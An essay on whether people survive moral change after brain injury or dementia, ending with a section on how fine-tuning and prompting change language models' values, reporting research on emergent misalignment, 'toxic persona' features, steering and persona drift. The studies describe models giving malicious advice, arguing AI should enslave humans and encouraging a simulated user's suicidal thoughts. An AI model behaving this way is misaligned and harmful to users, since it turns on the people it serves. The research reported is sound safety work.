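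Most people think that someone who loses their moral conscience must still meet their earlier obligations. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 289 Americans about J—, who takes out a $10,000 loan and gets a speeding ticket on the way home from the bank. J— then has a head injury and a brain repair, and in one version forgets how to swim, while in the other J— loses all moral conscience. Participants thought that losing a conscience made J— much more of a different person than forgetting how to swim did. But overall, 87 per cent said J— still had to repay the loan and 92 per cent said J— still had to pay the ticket, and it made no reliable difference which faculty J— had lost. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, though this didn't reliably affect the results.

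There is no comparable survey about the house and the marriage, but Tobia's remarks support the same conclusion. He acknowledges that the deteriorated Gage still seems to own the same house, owe the same taxes and be his mother's son. He thinks that even people who call the old nobleman a different man would confidently say that his wife is still his wife.

Tobia sees the nobleman's promise as an exception, because the wife might reasonably feel that the older man can't release her from what she promised the younger one. But she could refuse him without believing that he has become a different person. A man might give a friend his car keys before a party and ask him not to return them, whatever he says later. He is still the same person at midnight, and the friend keeps the keys because he asked him to when he was sober.

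De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the debt could belong to the body even if the person who incurred it is gone. Some people seem to think about debts in this way. In another experiment by Protzko and colleagues, surgeons swap the brains of two women, one of whom owes $2,000. Of the 257 participants who thought someone should pay, half took all the money from the account that went with the debtor's old body. Only 21 per cent took it all from the account that went with her brain, and the rest divided it. The loan result therefore can't prove that J— survived. In a later study, however, people who held the body responsible also tended to say that the person was wherever the body was. They tended to keep the debt with the debtor, which we wouldn't expect if they were separating legal from personal identity.

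Everett and colleagues tried to show that moral change has the kind of practical consequences we would expect from a change in identity. In the study in which a mad scientist swaps a loved one's brain with a stranger's, participants learned that doctors had enough medicine to save only one of the two patients. When both patients had lost their consciences, 23 per cent of participants would have saved neither, compared with 7 per cent when the patients were mentally unchanged and 5 per cent when they had lost their memories. Everett and colleagues concluded that participants were thinking at least partly about identity, because participants felt fewer duties towards someone who had lost his conscience.

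The choice to save neither patient makes more sense if a participant thought that people without a conscience were dangerous, or that their lives were worth less. If she thought her brother had gone and two strangers were left, she would still have a reason to save one of the strangers. We may also owe less to someone who treats us badly, even if we don't believe he has become someone else. A loan is therefore a better test than a duty of care of whether people think someone has become a different person, because a borrower has to repay it however unpleasant he becomes.

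### A third meaning of "not the same person"

This evidence contradicts the claim that people think a moral collapse replaces one individual with another. Reading "not the same person" as just "very different" is also inadequate, because it doesn't explain the direction effect. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe proposes a meaning that avoids both problems. Some words can apply to a thing either because it fits a description or because it meets an ideal. We might accept that a man with a laboratory post and a long list of publications is a scientist by profession, but say he isn't really a scientist because he doesn't care whether his results are true. Similarly, "He's not Phineas any more" could mean that the cruel man is Phineas by every ordinary description but lacks what people valued as most truly his.

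This reading fits the results well, because Phineas falls short of the ideal if he becomes cruel but not if he becomes kind, and neither change affects who owes the bank money. It hasn't been shown to be correct, though. Schwenkler and colleagues say their findings don't decide between Knobe's proposal, the idea of a good true self, and plain similarity.

The evidence that morality matters more than memory is also less secure than the first experiments suggested. Everett and colleagues repeated their brain-swap study with 288 people, changing only the choice at the end. This time participants judged their loved one's identity about the same whether the patients had lost their consciences, lost their memories or not changed at all. The researchers couldn't explain why. Participants still expected the loss of conscience to change their loved one's behaviour most, and to alter the loved one's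 relationships more than no mental change would.

Strohminger and Nichols concluded from their survey of carers that moral change damages a relationship because it makes the patient seem like someone else. But the second brain-swap study suggests that people can expect a relationship to suffer without thinking the person has become any less himself. If a husband loses all concern for his wife, she may dread living with him precisely because he is still her husband.

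Relatives' remarks about who the patient "really" is reflect their own values, too. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that the belief that the true self is good also affects what people think someone values. When Bruce Miller's tight-fisted, puritanical patient became relaxed and sexually tolerant, a relative who shared his new outlook might have said that the illness had revealed his true self, while one who shared his old outlook might have said that it had made him a different person.

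## Whose values are they after the damage?

Philosophers have looked for ways to decide who a patient really is, and what he really values, that don't depend on whether the person judging shares his outlook. They ask whether the patient has survived the change, whether the new values belong to him, how much his earlier wishes should count, and whether he deserves blame. The answers can differ, since a patient may be the same person as before and still not deserve blame for what he does now.

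### Who survives the loss of a conscience?

On Parfit's view, a person continues to exist through the persistence of mental states such as memories and desires. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if enough direct links of this kind hold between them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that "enough" means at least half the direct links that nearly everyone has from one day to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes psychological continuity as a chain of strong connections, so a woman of 90 can be continuous with a girl of six whose life she barely remembers.

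A patient who keeps his memories but loses his conscience easily meets this standard. Even after a sudden change like Gage's, most of the patient's memories, beliefs and skills are still there the next day. Frontotemporal dementia breaks even fewer links at a time, because the patient changes little from one day to the next. Over ten years, though, the direct links may weaken, and Parfit thought this was important. Steuwer (2020) explains in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that Parfit held that connectedness and continuity, rather than identity itself, matter in our concern for the future. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) also argued that a weak connection to an earlier self can reduce what someone deserves for that self's crimes and how far that self's promises bind him.

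Counting links has an odd result, however. If a man lost all concern for other people but kept thousands of trivial memories, the count would hardly fall. A follower of Parfit could give concern for others more weight, as most people in the experiments on the moral self would, but she would need to justify the weights.

Marya Schechtman ties identity to the story a person can tell about his own life. Gligorov and Langston explain that on her account the story must be linear, coherent and accurate. Frontotemporal dementia is a problem for this view because a patient's story can be fluent but wrong. Rankin's patients described themselves as the warm people they used to be, so their stories were coherent only because they left out the illness. If Schechtman insists on accuracy, such patients may lose their identity even though they remember their whole lives, but relaxing that requirement would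 let a patient keep his identity because he hasn't noticed how he has changed. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin, she compares identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time. This comparison fits these patients better, since a piece of music can change key and mood halfway through.

David DeGrazia's biological view gives the simplest answer, that the patient is the same individual because he is the same animal. Gligorov and Langston object that this leaves out the psychological changes people care about. They stop looking for a test of numerical identity and ask only whether the patient is still similar enough to his earlier self. But the biological view only has to establish who the patient is, not explain everything that matters about him, and on that question it agrees with Parfit's view and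 with how most people assign debts. None of these theories gives a good reason to think that a man who remembers his life has ceased to exist because he lost his conscience.

### Endorsing a desire

A person can survive a brain injury and have desires that seem foreign to him. Harry Frankfurt's explanation is that a desire is fully a person's own only if he identifies with it. In a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt wrote that if someone does what he wants and is wholeheartedly behind the desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" when judging his responsibility. Frankfurt added that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind.

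Frankfurt's account classifies many patients' desires sensibly. The Parkinson's patient who gambles and hates himself for it has a craving that isn't his own in Frankfurt's sense. The Dutch man who loved Johnny Cash while his electrodes were on was delighted with his new taste, so it counts as his, even though it vanished when the battery ran down.

However, damage can also change what a person endorses. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, discusses an imaginary case from Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman. Jane has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anaesthetic, a surgeon secretly implants miserly desires, along with the desire to have them, and she wakes up thinking that her old generosity was misguided. On Frankfurt's view, her meanness is now as fully her own as a lifelong miser's is. Real damage could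 produce the same result by removing attitudes instead of adding them. A patient who has lost his concern for others but can still feel ashamed will disown what he does. One who has also lost his shame will endorse it, so on Frankfurt's view his conduct is more his own even though the damage is greater.

Sharp and Wasserman try to repair this with a test from the philosopher John Christman. They ask whether Jane would feel alienated from her meanness if she thought hard, and without distortion, about how she acquired it. De Marco replies with the case of Sadie, who has the same operation, except that the surgeon also weakens her dislike of acquiring desires this way. Sadie resents the operation a little but is content with the result, so she passes the test, although she seems no more responsible for her meanness than Jane. Weimer's *Beyond History* identifies the underlying weakness: a person's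 present state of mind determines her answer. A patient with frontotemporal dementia who is told that a disease has made him cold may just shrug, and his indifference may be another symptom.

### Values that arrive overnight

Alfred Mele argues that we also have to look at how someone came to have their values. In one of his stories, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. While she sleeps, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. She endorses what she does, but it is hard to blame her. Mele thinks that valuing something means both being drawn to it and believing it is good, so the manipulators have changed her judgement as well as her urges.

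He concludes that someone isn't morally responsible for an action if four conditions all hold:

1. For years, his values ruled out even acquiring a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, which he neither agreed to nor brought on himself, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the action attractive.
4. Because of the change, he can't bring himself to do otherwise, or he can do so only through other new values that are radically unlike his old ones.

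The inability in the fourth condition is the kind Martin Luther is supposed to have meant when he said he could do no other. He saw his duty too clearly to act against it, though he was physically able to.

The woman's new values are suspect because they bypassed her ability to assess, accept or revise what she values. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* describes a related distinction by Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel between influences that people perceive and process, such as conversation, and those that reach the brain by another route. A man made selfish by a tumour has no chance to argue against the change, as he would if a friend were talking him into it.

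Bypassing alone can't excuse someone, because it happens all the time. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, recount Mele's example of Carl, who is trying to give up snacks. Subliminal messages give him a medium-strength but resistible urge to eat a snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. He is as able to resist this urge as an ordinary one, so its source hardly matters. Mele's conditions therefore also require a radical change.

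Unlike manipulation, a brain injury involves no manipulator. This difference matters to some philosophers, who think that manipulated people are less responsible because another person is controlling them. De Marco and Cyr test this idea by imagining Natalie, a gentle woman whose values turn murderous overnight because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If the kind woman who is manipulated in Mele's story has an excuse, Natalie seems to have the same one, although nobody planned the change. For brain damage, then, bypassing the person's own control over their values is a better explanation of the excuse than control by someone else.

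### When the damage only takes something away

Natalie gains murderous desires, but most of the patients with frontal damage seem to lose concerns rather than gain aims. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, gives a closer parallel. Matt used to be selfish and worked for years to become a good father. He still wants things for himself, but his daughter comes first. One night scientists erase his concern for her and change nothing else. The next day he borrows money for a new car instead of her education.

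Matt seems to have as good an excuse as someone with implanted values, yet Mele's conditions don't cover him. Matt has always wanted nice things, so his old values never ruled out a desire for a car. De Marco therefore changes the conditions, asking instead whether the person's old values would have stopped him from deciding to act this way in a similar situation, and whether bypassing has made a desire stronger relative to concerns that would once have competed with it.

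Krajbich's patients, who kept more of the money in the games, had presumably always liked money, as nearly everyone does. Their desire for it was still their own, but they had no say in losing the sense of guilt that would have limited it.

### A conversion the patient welcomes

Most of these stories describe people who get worse. De Marco also discusses Mele's example of Paul, a mediocre father who has been content to be selfish for years. While he sleeps, scientists implant a good father's values in him. Paul wakes up surprised at how much he cares about his daughter, thinks it over and wholeheartedly embraces the change. Later that day he takes out a loan for her education. Suppose instead that a blow to the head has the same effect, and Paul says he is glad of it when his doctors explain what happened.

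On Frankfurt's view, Paul's new devotion is his own from the first morning. Mele thinks Paul deserves no credit for the loan. Both can be right if we separate credit from ownership. Paul did nothing to become a loving father, so it would be strange to praise him for becoming one. But if his concern lasts, it is still a value, and there is no one else it could belong to.

It would also be strange to deny him credit for the rest of his life. In another of De Marco's examples, rivals of Jim, a high-school basketball star, pay a neuroscientist to implant a moderate liking for soccer in him. Jim starts playing, thinks carefully about it over the years, and becomes a professional. Late in his career, he signs for a team that a brutal government uses for propaganda. Few people would excuse him because of where his love of soccer came from. De Marco suggests that people regain responsibility by judging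 the new value for themselves, drawing on attitudes they held before the change. Paul's reflection on the first morning can't be enough, because then the scientists' work would hardly affect his responsibility. How much more he needs to do is unclear.

*Beyond History* discusses a further requirement, that someone must remain willing and able to review a value in light of new evidence and give it up if he judges that best. Paul can do this. He might find after a year that he is spoiling his daughter, and change course. The patient with frontotemporal dementia who built a rigid set of values around pigs probably couldn't, however much he enjoyed them. Values that result from an injury can therefore become fully someone's own if his judgement is intact, but this is much less likely when a disease keeps eroding his judgement, even if he welcomes every change.

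### Nobody chose their first values

Philosophers who follow Frankfurt are sometimes called structuralists, because they look at how a person's attitudes fit together now rather than where those attitudes came from. Their strong reply to Mele is that nobody chose their first values either. Michael McKenna calls it "dumb luck" which values children start with. If an origin outside our control made a value foreign to us, none of us would have any values of our own.

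Mele answers with the case of Mickey, a kind little boy who is only just old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and he gleefully does something unkind the next day. Blaming him seems unfair, even though he wasn't yet responsible for the kind values he lost. Mele points out that Mickey had already begun to learn from the consequences of his behaviour and adjust it, and would probably not have been nasty without the interference. McKenna himself thinks it doesn't matter how children get their first values, but he doesn't extend this to adults.

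The structuralists are right that a value can be someone's own even if they didn't choose how they got it. But a normal upbringing gives values to a child who has none to lose, largely through what the child sees, hears and can later question. An injury like E.V.R.'s removes values an adult has spent decades shaping. The woman run over at 15 months had no earlier values for the injury to displace, so Mele's conditions don't excuse her. If she has an excuse, it is that she never became able to appreciate moral reasons. McKenna and Mele both allow that some values may impair moral agency in this way.

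### Should earlier wishes decide?

Families and doctors often have to act before anyone settles whether a patient's changed values are the patient's own. The best-known dispute concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how Margo painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed an advance directive (a document setting out her wishes about future treatment) refusing life-saving care if she developed dementia.

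Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a painting session, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiences she enjoys but can no longer form a view of her life, so her last considered view still applies. Dworkin thinks respect for her autonomy also supports following the directive, because autonomy protects the ability to live by one's own sense of what is important, and she last used that ability when she made the directive.

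Rebecca Dresser sides with the present patient, arguing that people's interests depend on their current capacities. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, quotes her as calling it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Dresser would therefore give weight to Margo's contentment and none to Margo's earlier opinion of it.

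Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) rejects Dworkin's claim that people with Alzheimer's can no longer generate critical interests. She argues that many of them can still value things, even if they can't survey their whole lives. People who value something think they are right to do so, tie it to their self-respect, and think it matters apart from how it makes them feel. In later work, Jaworska requires only caring, meaning a sustained emotional involvement with something. She gives authority to a patient's present outlook as long as the patient can still care in this way.

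### The rabbi who wants shellfish

Frontotemporal dementia challenges these positions more than Alzheimer's does, because a patient in the early years can argue for what he wants. Gligorov and Langston imagine a rabbi with the behavioural variant who starts asking for shellfish, which his religion forbids. Suppose he also tells his family that he wasted fifty years following the dietary rules.

Dworkin defends the earlier self only after someone has lost the ability to judge his life as a whole. The rabbi has just judged his, so Dworkin's test seems to favour letting him eat the shellfish. Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that only genuine convictions count. Nobody would treat opinions voiced under a hallucinogenic drug as authentic, and dementia alters the mind too. But Dworkin would then need a way to tell a genuine change of mind from a symptom, and the rabbi's fluency isn't enough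 to do that. Carter herself gives more weight to a patient's settled present dispositions, and would treat Margo despite the directive.

Under Dresser's approach, the rabbi can have shellfish if he enjoys it and can no longer care about the rule. Jaworska would ask whether he values eating it or only craves it. Changes in eating are one of the six diagnostic features of his disease, so if he just grabs prawns from other people's plates, he doesn't value eating them. He may value it if he is proud of having thrown off the rules and thinks it would be a mistake to go back.

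Franklin-Hall objects that on Jaworska's approach, whether a patient's old value counts depends on whether she still cares about unrelated things. He imagines Ms Bell, who gives away the family heirlooms she once meant to pass on. At 85 she no longer cares about keeping them but does care about other things, so her old wish doesn't count. At 88 she can't care about anything, and the wish counts again. He proposes asking about each value separately. A person has revised a value only if she can still understand and appreciate why it used to matter, so that it makes sense to ask why she changed her mind. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says of a patient who can no longer do this that "the disease changed her mind". For such a patient, Franklin-Hall argues, the old value keeps some authority alongside her present concerns.

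This test suits frontotemporal dementia best, because patients often still know a rule they have stopped caring about. Franklin-Hall requires emotional appreciation as well as knowledge, so a rabbi who can recite every dietary law but feels nothing for any of them hasn't truly revised his commitment. But healthy people who leave a religion may also feel nothing for it. Franklin-Hall replies that they can still see what once appealed to them, and admits that the difference may be one of degree. In practice, it would help to know whether the rabbi had lost feeling for religion alone or for his wife, friends and work at the same time.

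When a person's old and new concerns conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining him as he was just before the illness, watching his present self and knowing he will soon be in that position. A devout rabbi might let his future self eat as much cake as he likes but no prawns. Gligorov and Langston reach the same answer for a different reason, which is that eating shellfish could cut the rabbi off from his family and congregation, while eating cake would not. That reason would no longer apply if the congregation didn't mind.

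They also suggest that an advance directive may lapse when the patient has become too unlike the person who wrote it. This would defeat the purpose of many directives, since some people write them because they fear becoming someone very different. Gligorov and Langston note that a patient needs the capacity to make medical decisions to revoke a directive. Someone in the early stages of frontotemporal dementia may still have that capacity, and could revoke the directive after his judgement has begun to change.

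### Can anyone blame the schoolteacher?

A court convicted the schoolteacher before anyone knew about his tumour. The traditional insanity defence might not have helped him even if his lawyers had known. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, a disease of the mind excuses a defendant only if it kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The schoolteacher knew his behaviour was unacceptable. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, also excuses people whose mental disease leaves them without substantial capacity to obey the law. He would have had a better case under that test, because he propositioned staff on the treatment programme even though doing so could send him to prison. But he had also hidden his conduct for weeks, so he had some control over when he acted.

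Neither test addresses whether the schoolteacher's desire was his own. De Marco suggests that bypassing could help explain cases like this one, but the schoolteacher doesn't fit Mele's four conditions well. If he had always had some attraction to children, his old values can't have ruled out the desire. De Marco's revision for people like Matt deals with that problem, because it requires only that his old values would have stopped him from acting. The fourth condition is harder to meet. The schoolteacher was afraid he would rape his landlady, so he apparently still had an older concern that gave him a reason to resist.

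Failing to meet Mele's conditions doesn't make the schoolteacher guilty, since Mele doesn't claim that they cover every excuse. De Marco thinks a less extreme change can reduce responsibility without removing it, which seems the fairest verdict here. The best reason for it is that the tumour weakened the schoolteacher's control and probably his concern for others. The claim that the desire wasn't his is the weakest defence, because nobody knows whether he had it before the tumour.

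If people regain responsibility by reviewing their new values in light of their old ones, someone with permanent damage may never regain it. J.S. never voiced regret and blamed other people for his outbursts, so we might have to excuse him for the rest of his life while still stopping him from hitting nurses.

The schoolteacher's period of recovery matters to how we judge his relapse. A drunk driver can be to blame for a crash he was in no state to avoid, because he chose to drink. After the first operation, the schoolteacher knew what a tumour could do to him. When the headache returned and he began collecting pornography again, he could have told his doctors at once, and we might blame him for keeping quiet even if we excuse what followed. But the tumour may already have weakened the concern that would have made him tell them.

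## What does fine-tuning change in a language model that a prompt does not?

In Mele's thought experiments, manipulators replace a kind woman's values overnight, and engineers can do something similar to a language model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can turn a cautious assistant into one that recommends crime, but a prompt can also get a model to recommend crime. The two might differ only in how long the effect lasts, or fine-tuning might change the model more deeply.

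A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers and stores some of them, then uses the stored numbers to predict what comes next. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, draws on 64,000 links to earlier text through these stored numbers after just over 100 tokens. A prompt acts through this temporary store, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses to compute all of these numbers.

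### Bad code, then bad advice about everything

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

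Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. After training on bad car advice, the model listed robbing a bank among ways to make money quickly, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work. Training on correct answers had no such effect, so the misalignment came from the content of the examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

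A loss of safety training, much like the loss of self-control that can follow an injury, can't fully explain why the bad examples made the model misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

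How often a fine-tuned model misbehaves depends on the questions and the scoring. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter standard than Betley's group, so their percentages aren't comparable with the original ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used eight of the open-ended questions from Betley's group and the same scoring method. They fine-tuned four freely available models on 5,400 examples of either sound or subtly harmful advice, and collected 30 answers to each question. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

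| Model | After harmful medical advice | After harmful legal advice | After harmful security advice | Highest rate after sound advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

These models gave misaligned answers far more often than models fine-tuned on sound advice, but even the worst of them did so only about a third of the time.

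### Villains the model already knew

Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can lead it to suggest robbing a bank. The leading explanation is that during pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including the words of villains, con artists and satirists. Predicting what they will say next requires some representation of their traits. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including a villain's persona, which brings the rest of the villain's behaviour with it.

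Wang and colleagues looked for this persona inside GPT-4o. The numbers a model computes for a token can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable concepts. To find these directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into separate components called features. It found 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and tested each by activation steering:

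new activity = old activity + (strength × direction of the feature)

The feature with the strongest effect was called the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour.

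Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by rewarding them for wrong answers. A reward is a score, so it contains far less information than thousands of written examples. The models still became broadly misaligned, and some mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their working. The researchers suggest that the training drew on something the models had already learned.

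Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Features picked at random almost never had this effect. But only a fifth of the features selected for their meaning produced misalignment, and those that rose most during fine-tuning were no more effective than the others. The strongest features in Gemma 2 also produced different kinds of bad behaviour, from talk of world domination to rigid rules for how men and women should behave. Fine-tuning therefore seems to draw on a mixture of bad characters rather than one.

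In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a more direct way to find such directions. Their method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically extracts a matching direction, called a persona vector. Engineers can use the vector to monitor the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or add it during fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring the trait. Adding it works because the vector already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the bad examples, so training is less likely to build that shift into the weights.

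If these characters come from pretraining, pretraining on different text should produce different tendencies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model answered questions with one acceptable and one misaligned option, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its own goals. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. When about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the figure fell to 9 per cent. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51 per cent.

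The benefit of the good examples lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Pretraining therefore influences what later training can produce, but the effect isn't simple, because the model trained on more text about bad AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one.

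### How far the change spreads, and how easily it reverses

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads beyond the subject of the training examples. They fine-tuned five models with many different settings and compared how often each showed the trait inside and outside that subject. The results fell close to a line:

z(outside) ≈ α + β × z(inside)

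Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. With a larger β, the same increase in a habit inside the subject brings a bigger increase outside it. Suppose that 84 per cent of a model's medical answers are unsafe and α is −1. If β is 0.63, z outside is −0.37, which means about 36 per cent of answers on another subject are unsafe. If β is 0.37, the figure is about 26 per cent.

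Those two values of β come from models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repairs. A model processes text in stages called layers. The higher value is for models in which training could change only the first three layers, and the lower one is for models in which it could change only the last three. Most other settings, such as the length of training, reduced the spread mainly by weakening the original lesson. The spread also depends on the trait, as excessive flattery spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained. A prompt can play a part in fine-tuning too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) links the spread of a trained behaviour to how the persona that the training context brings out compares with the model's default one.

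Emergent misalignment can be surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment was almost gone. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. The earlier training probably hadn't destroyed the model's assistant persona, since so few examples could hardly have rebuilt it. More likely, the new examples made that persona dominant again.

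The recovery was incomplete, though. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had largely stopped giving malicious advice, but it was more likely to write insecure code, the behaviour it was first fine-tuned on, than the model retrained on secure code.

### Thirty-six questionnaire items

The bad examples in these experiments came from language models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, instead fine-tuned models on items from personality questionnaires designed for people. The "dark triad" consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically). The researchers first had 318 people fill in questionnaires and do tasks that measured risk-taking, moral judgement and willingness to deceive.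 Taking pleasure in other people's suffering was the trait that most closely linked the three dark traits.

Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned models to have dark traits, using as few as 36 questionnaire items, and gave them some of the same text-based tests. The models' answers shifted on tests they had not trained on, and the researchers report that the pattern closely matched that of people with dark traits. So few items could hardly teach a model a whole personality, which supports the idea that the model already had the pattern.

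It is weaker evidence that a model and a person have these traits for the same reasons. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of selfish and manipulative people, so a model can learn which answers go together without anything like a lack of empathy causing them. The study also compares altered models with people who have these personalities, not with patients whose character had changed.

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained models to pick one of four responses to each of 1,000 everyday situations, such as a neighbour looking at the house. One version learned to pick depressive responses, another suspicious ones and a third healthy ones. The training target was only the number of the response, so the models were not trained to write gloomy or suspicious sentences. Even so, the depressive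 and suspicious versions became more likely to complete open-ended phrases such as "I feel" with negative or threatening words, and their patterns differed.

Training the models on choices also changed the words they put after "I feel", as a change of values would, though we can't infer feelings from those words. Milano and Marocco think that, by contrast, asking a model to act depressed produces a stereotype and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

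### Can a prompt do the same thing?

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six specialised versions of each of three models, made once with prompts and once with fine-tuning. Each version focused on an area such as numbers, space or social life. When the versions processed the same stories, the internal activity of the six fine-tuned versions was 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than that of the six prompted ones.

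That result is weak evidence that fine-tuning goes deeper, because distance is a poor measure of depth. The study was also about areas of thought, not values. Sourati and colleagues fine-tuned other models on text rewritten in odd styles, including pirate English, and by a related measure these models differed from one another nearly four times as much as the specialised ones did. Learning to write like a pirate changes a model a lot internally, but we wouldn't say it changes the model's values. The ratio also depends on the prompts and the amount of training, so it isn't a general figure.

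Prompts can also produce emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues showed that a prompt containing narrow examples of bad answers can lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, presenting the same answers either as examples of an assistant's replies or as documents to consult. A susceptible Gemini model gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often with the examples than with the documents, which had almost no effect. The gap remained when the researchers counted only questions far removed from money, danger, medicine and crime.

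Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did. The difference may be partly due to phrasing, since a model had written the answers. But in both studies, descriptions of bad behaviour had much less effect than examples that presented it as the way an assistant answers.

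Only some models are susceptible to such prompts. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini, and several other models Liu and colleagues tested showed none. But fine-tuning made all four of Vetter's models misaligned. Those models were smaller and older than most of those Liu and colleagues prompted, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model away from its usual persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity for these roles from the average for the normal assistant. They call the resulting direction the assistant axis, with the helpful assistant at one end and characters such as ghosts and bards towards the other. A similar direction already exists in models that have only been pretrained, where it favours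 helpful human roles such as therapists and consultants.

The researchers then had other models play users in hundreds of conversations. Requests for help with code or writing kept the assistant near its usual place on the axis. Emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved it away, although nobody had told it to play a role. One model eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Moving away didn't always cause harm, since angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but it made harmful answers more likely. When the researchers limited how far the models' activity could move along the axis, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of ability on the tests they ran.

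Prompting and fine-tuning both seem to move a model along directions it learned in pretraining, but they differ in which tendencies the model returns to afterwards. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted well where a reply would fall on the axis, but predicted poorly how far it would move from the previous reply. A model that has drifted in an emotional conversation may therefore return to its usual persona when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice returns to its altered tendencies instead, and needs a prompt, steering or more training to shift it away from them.

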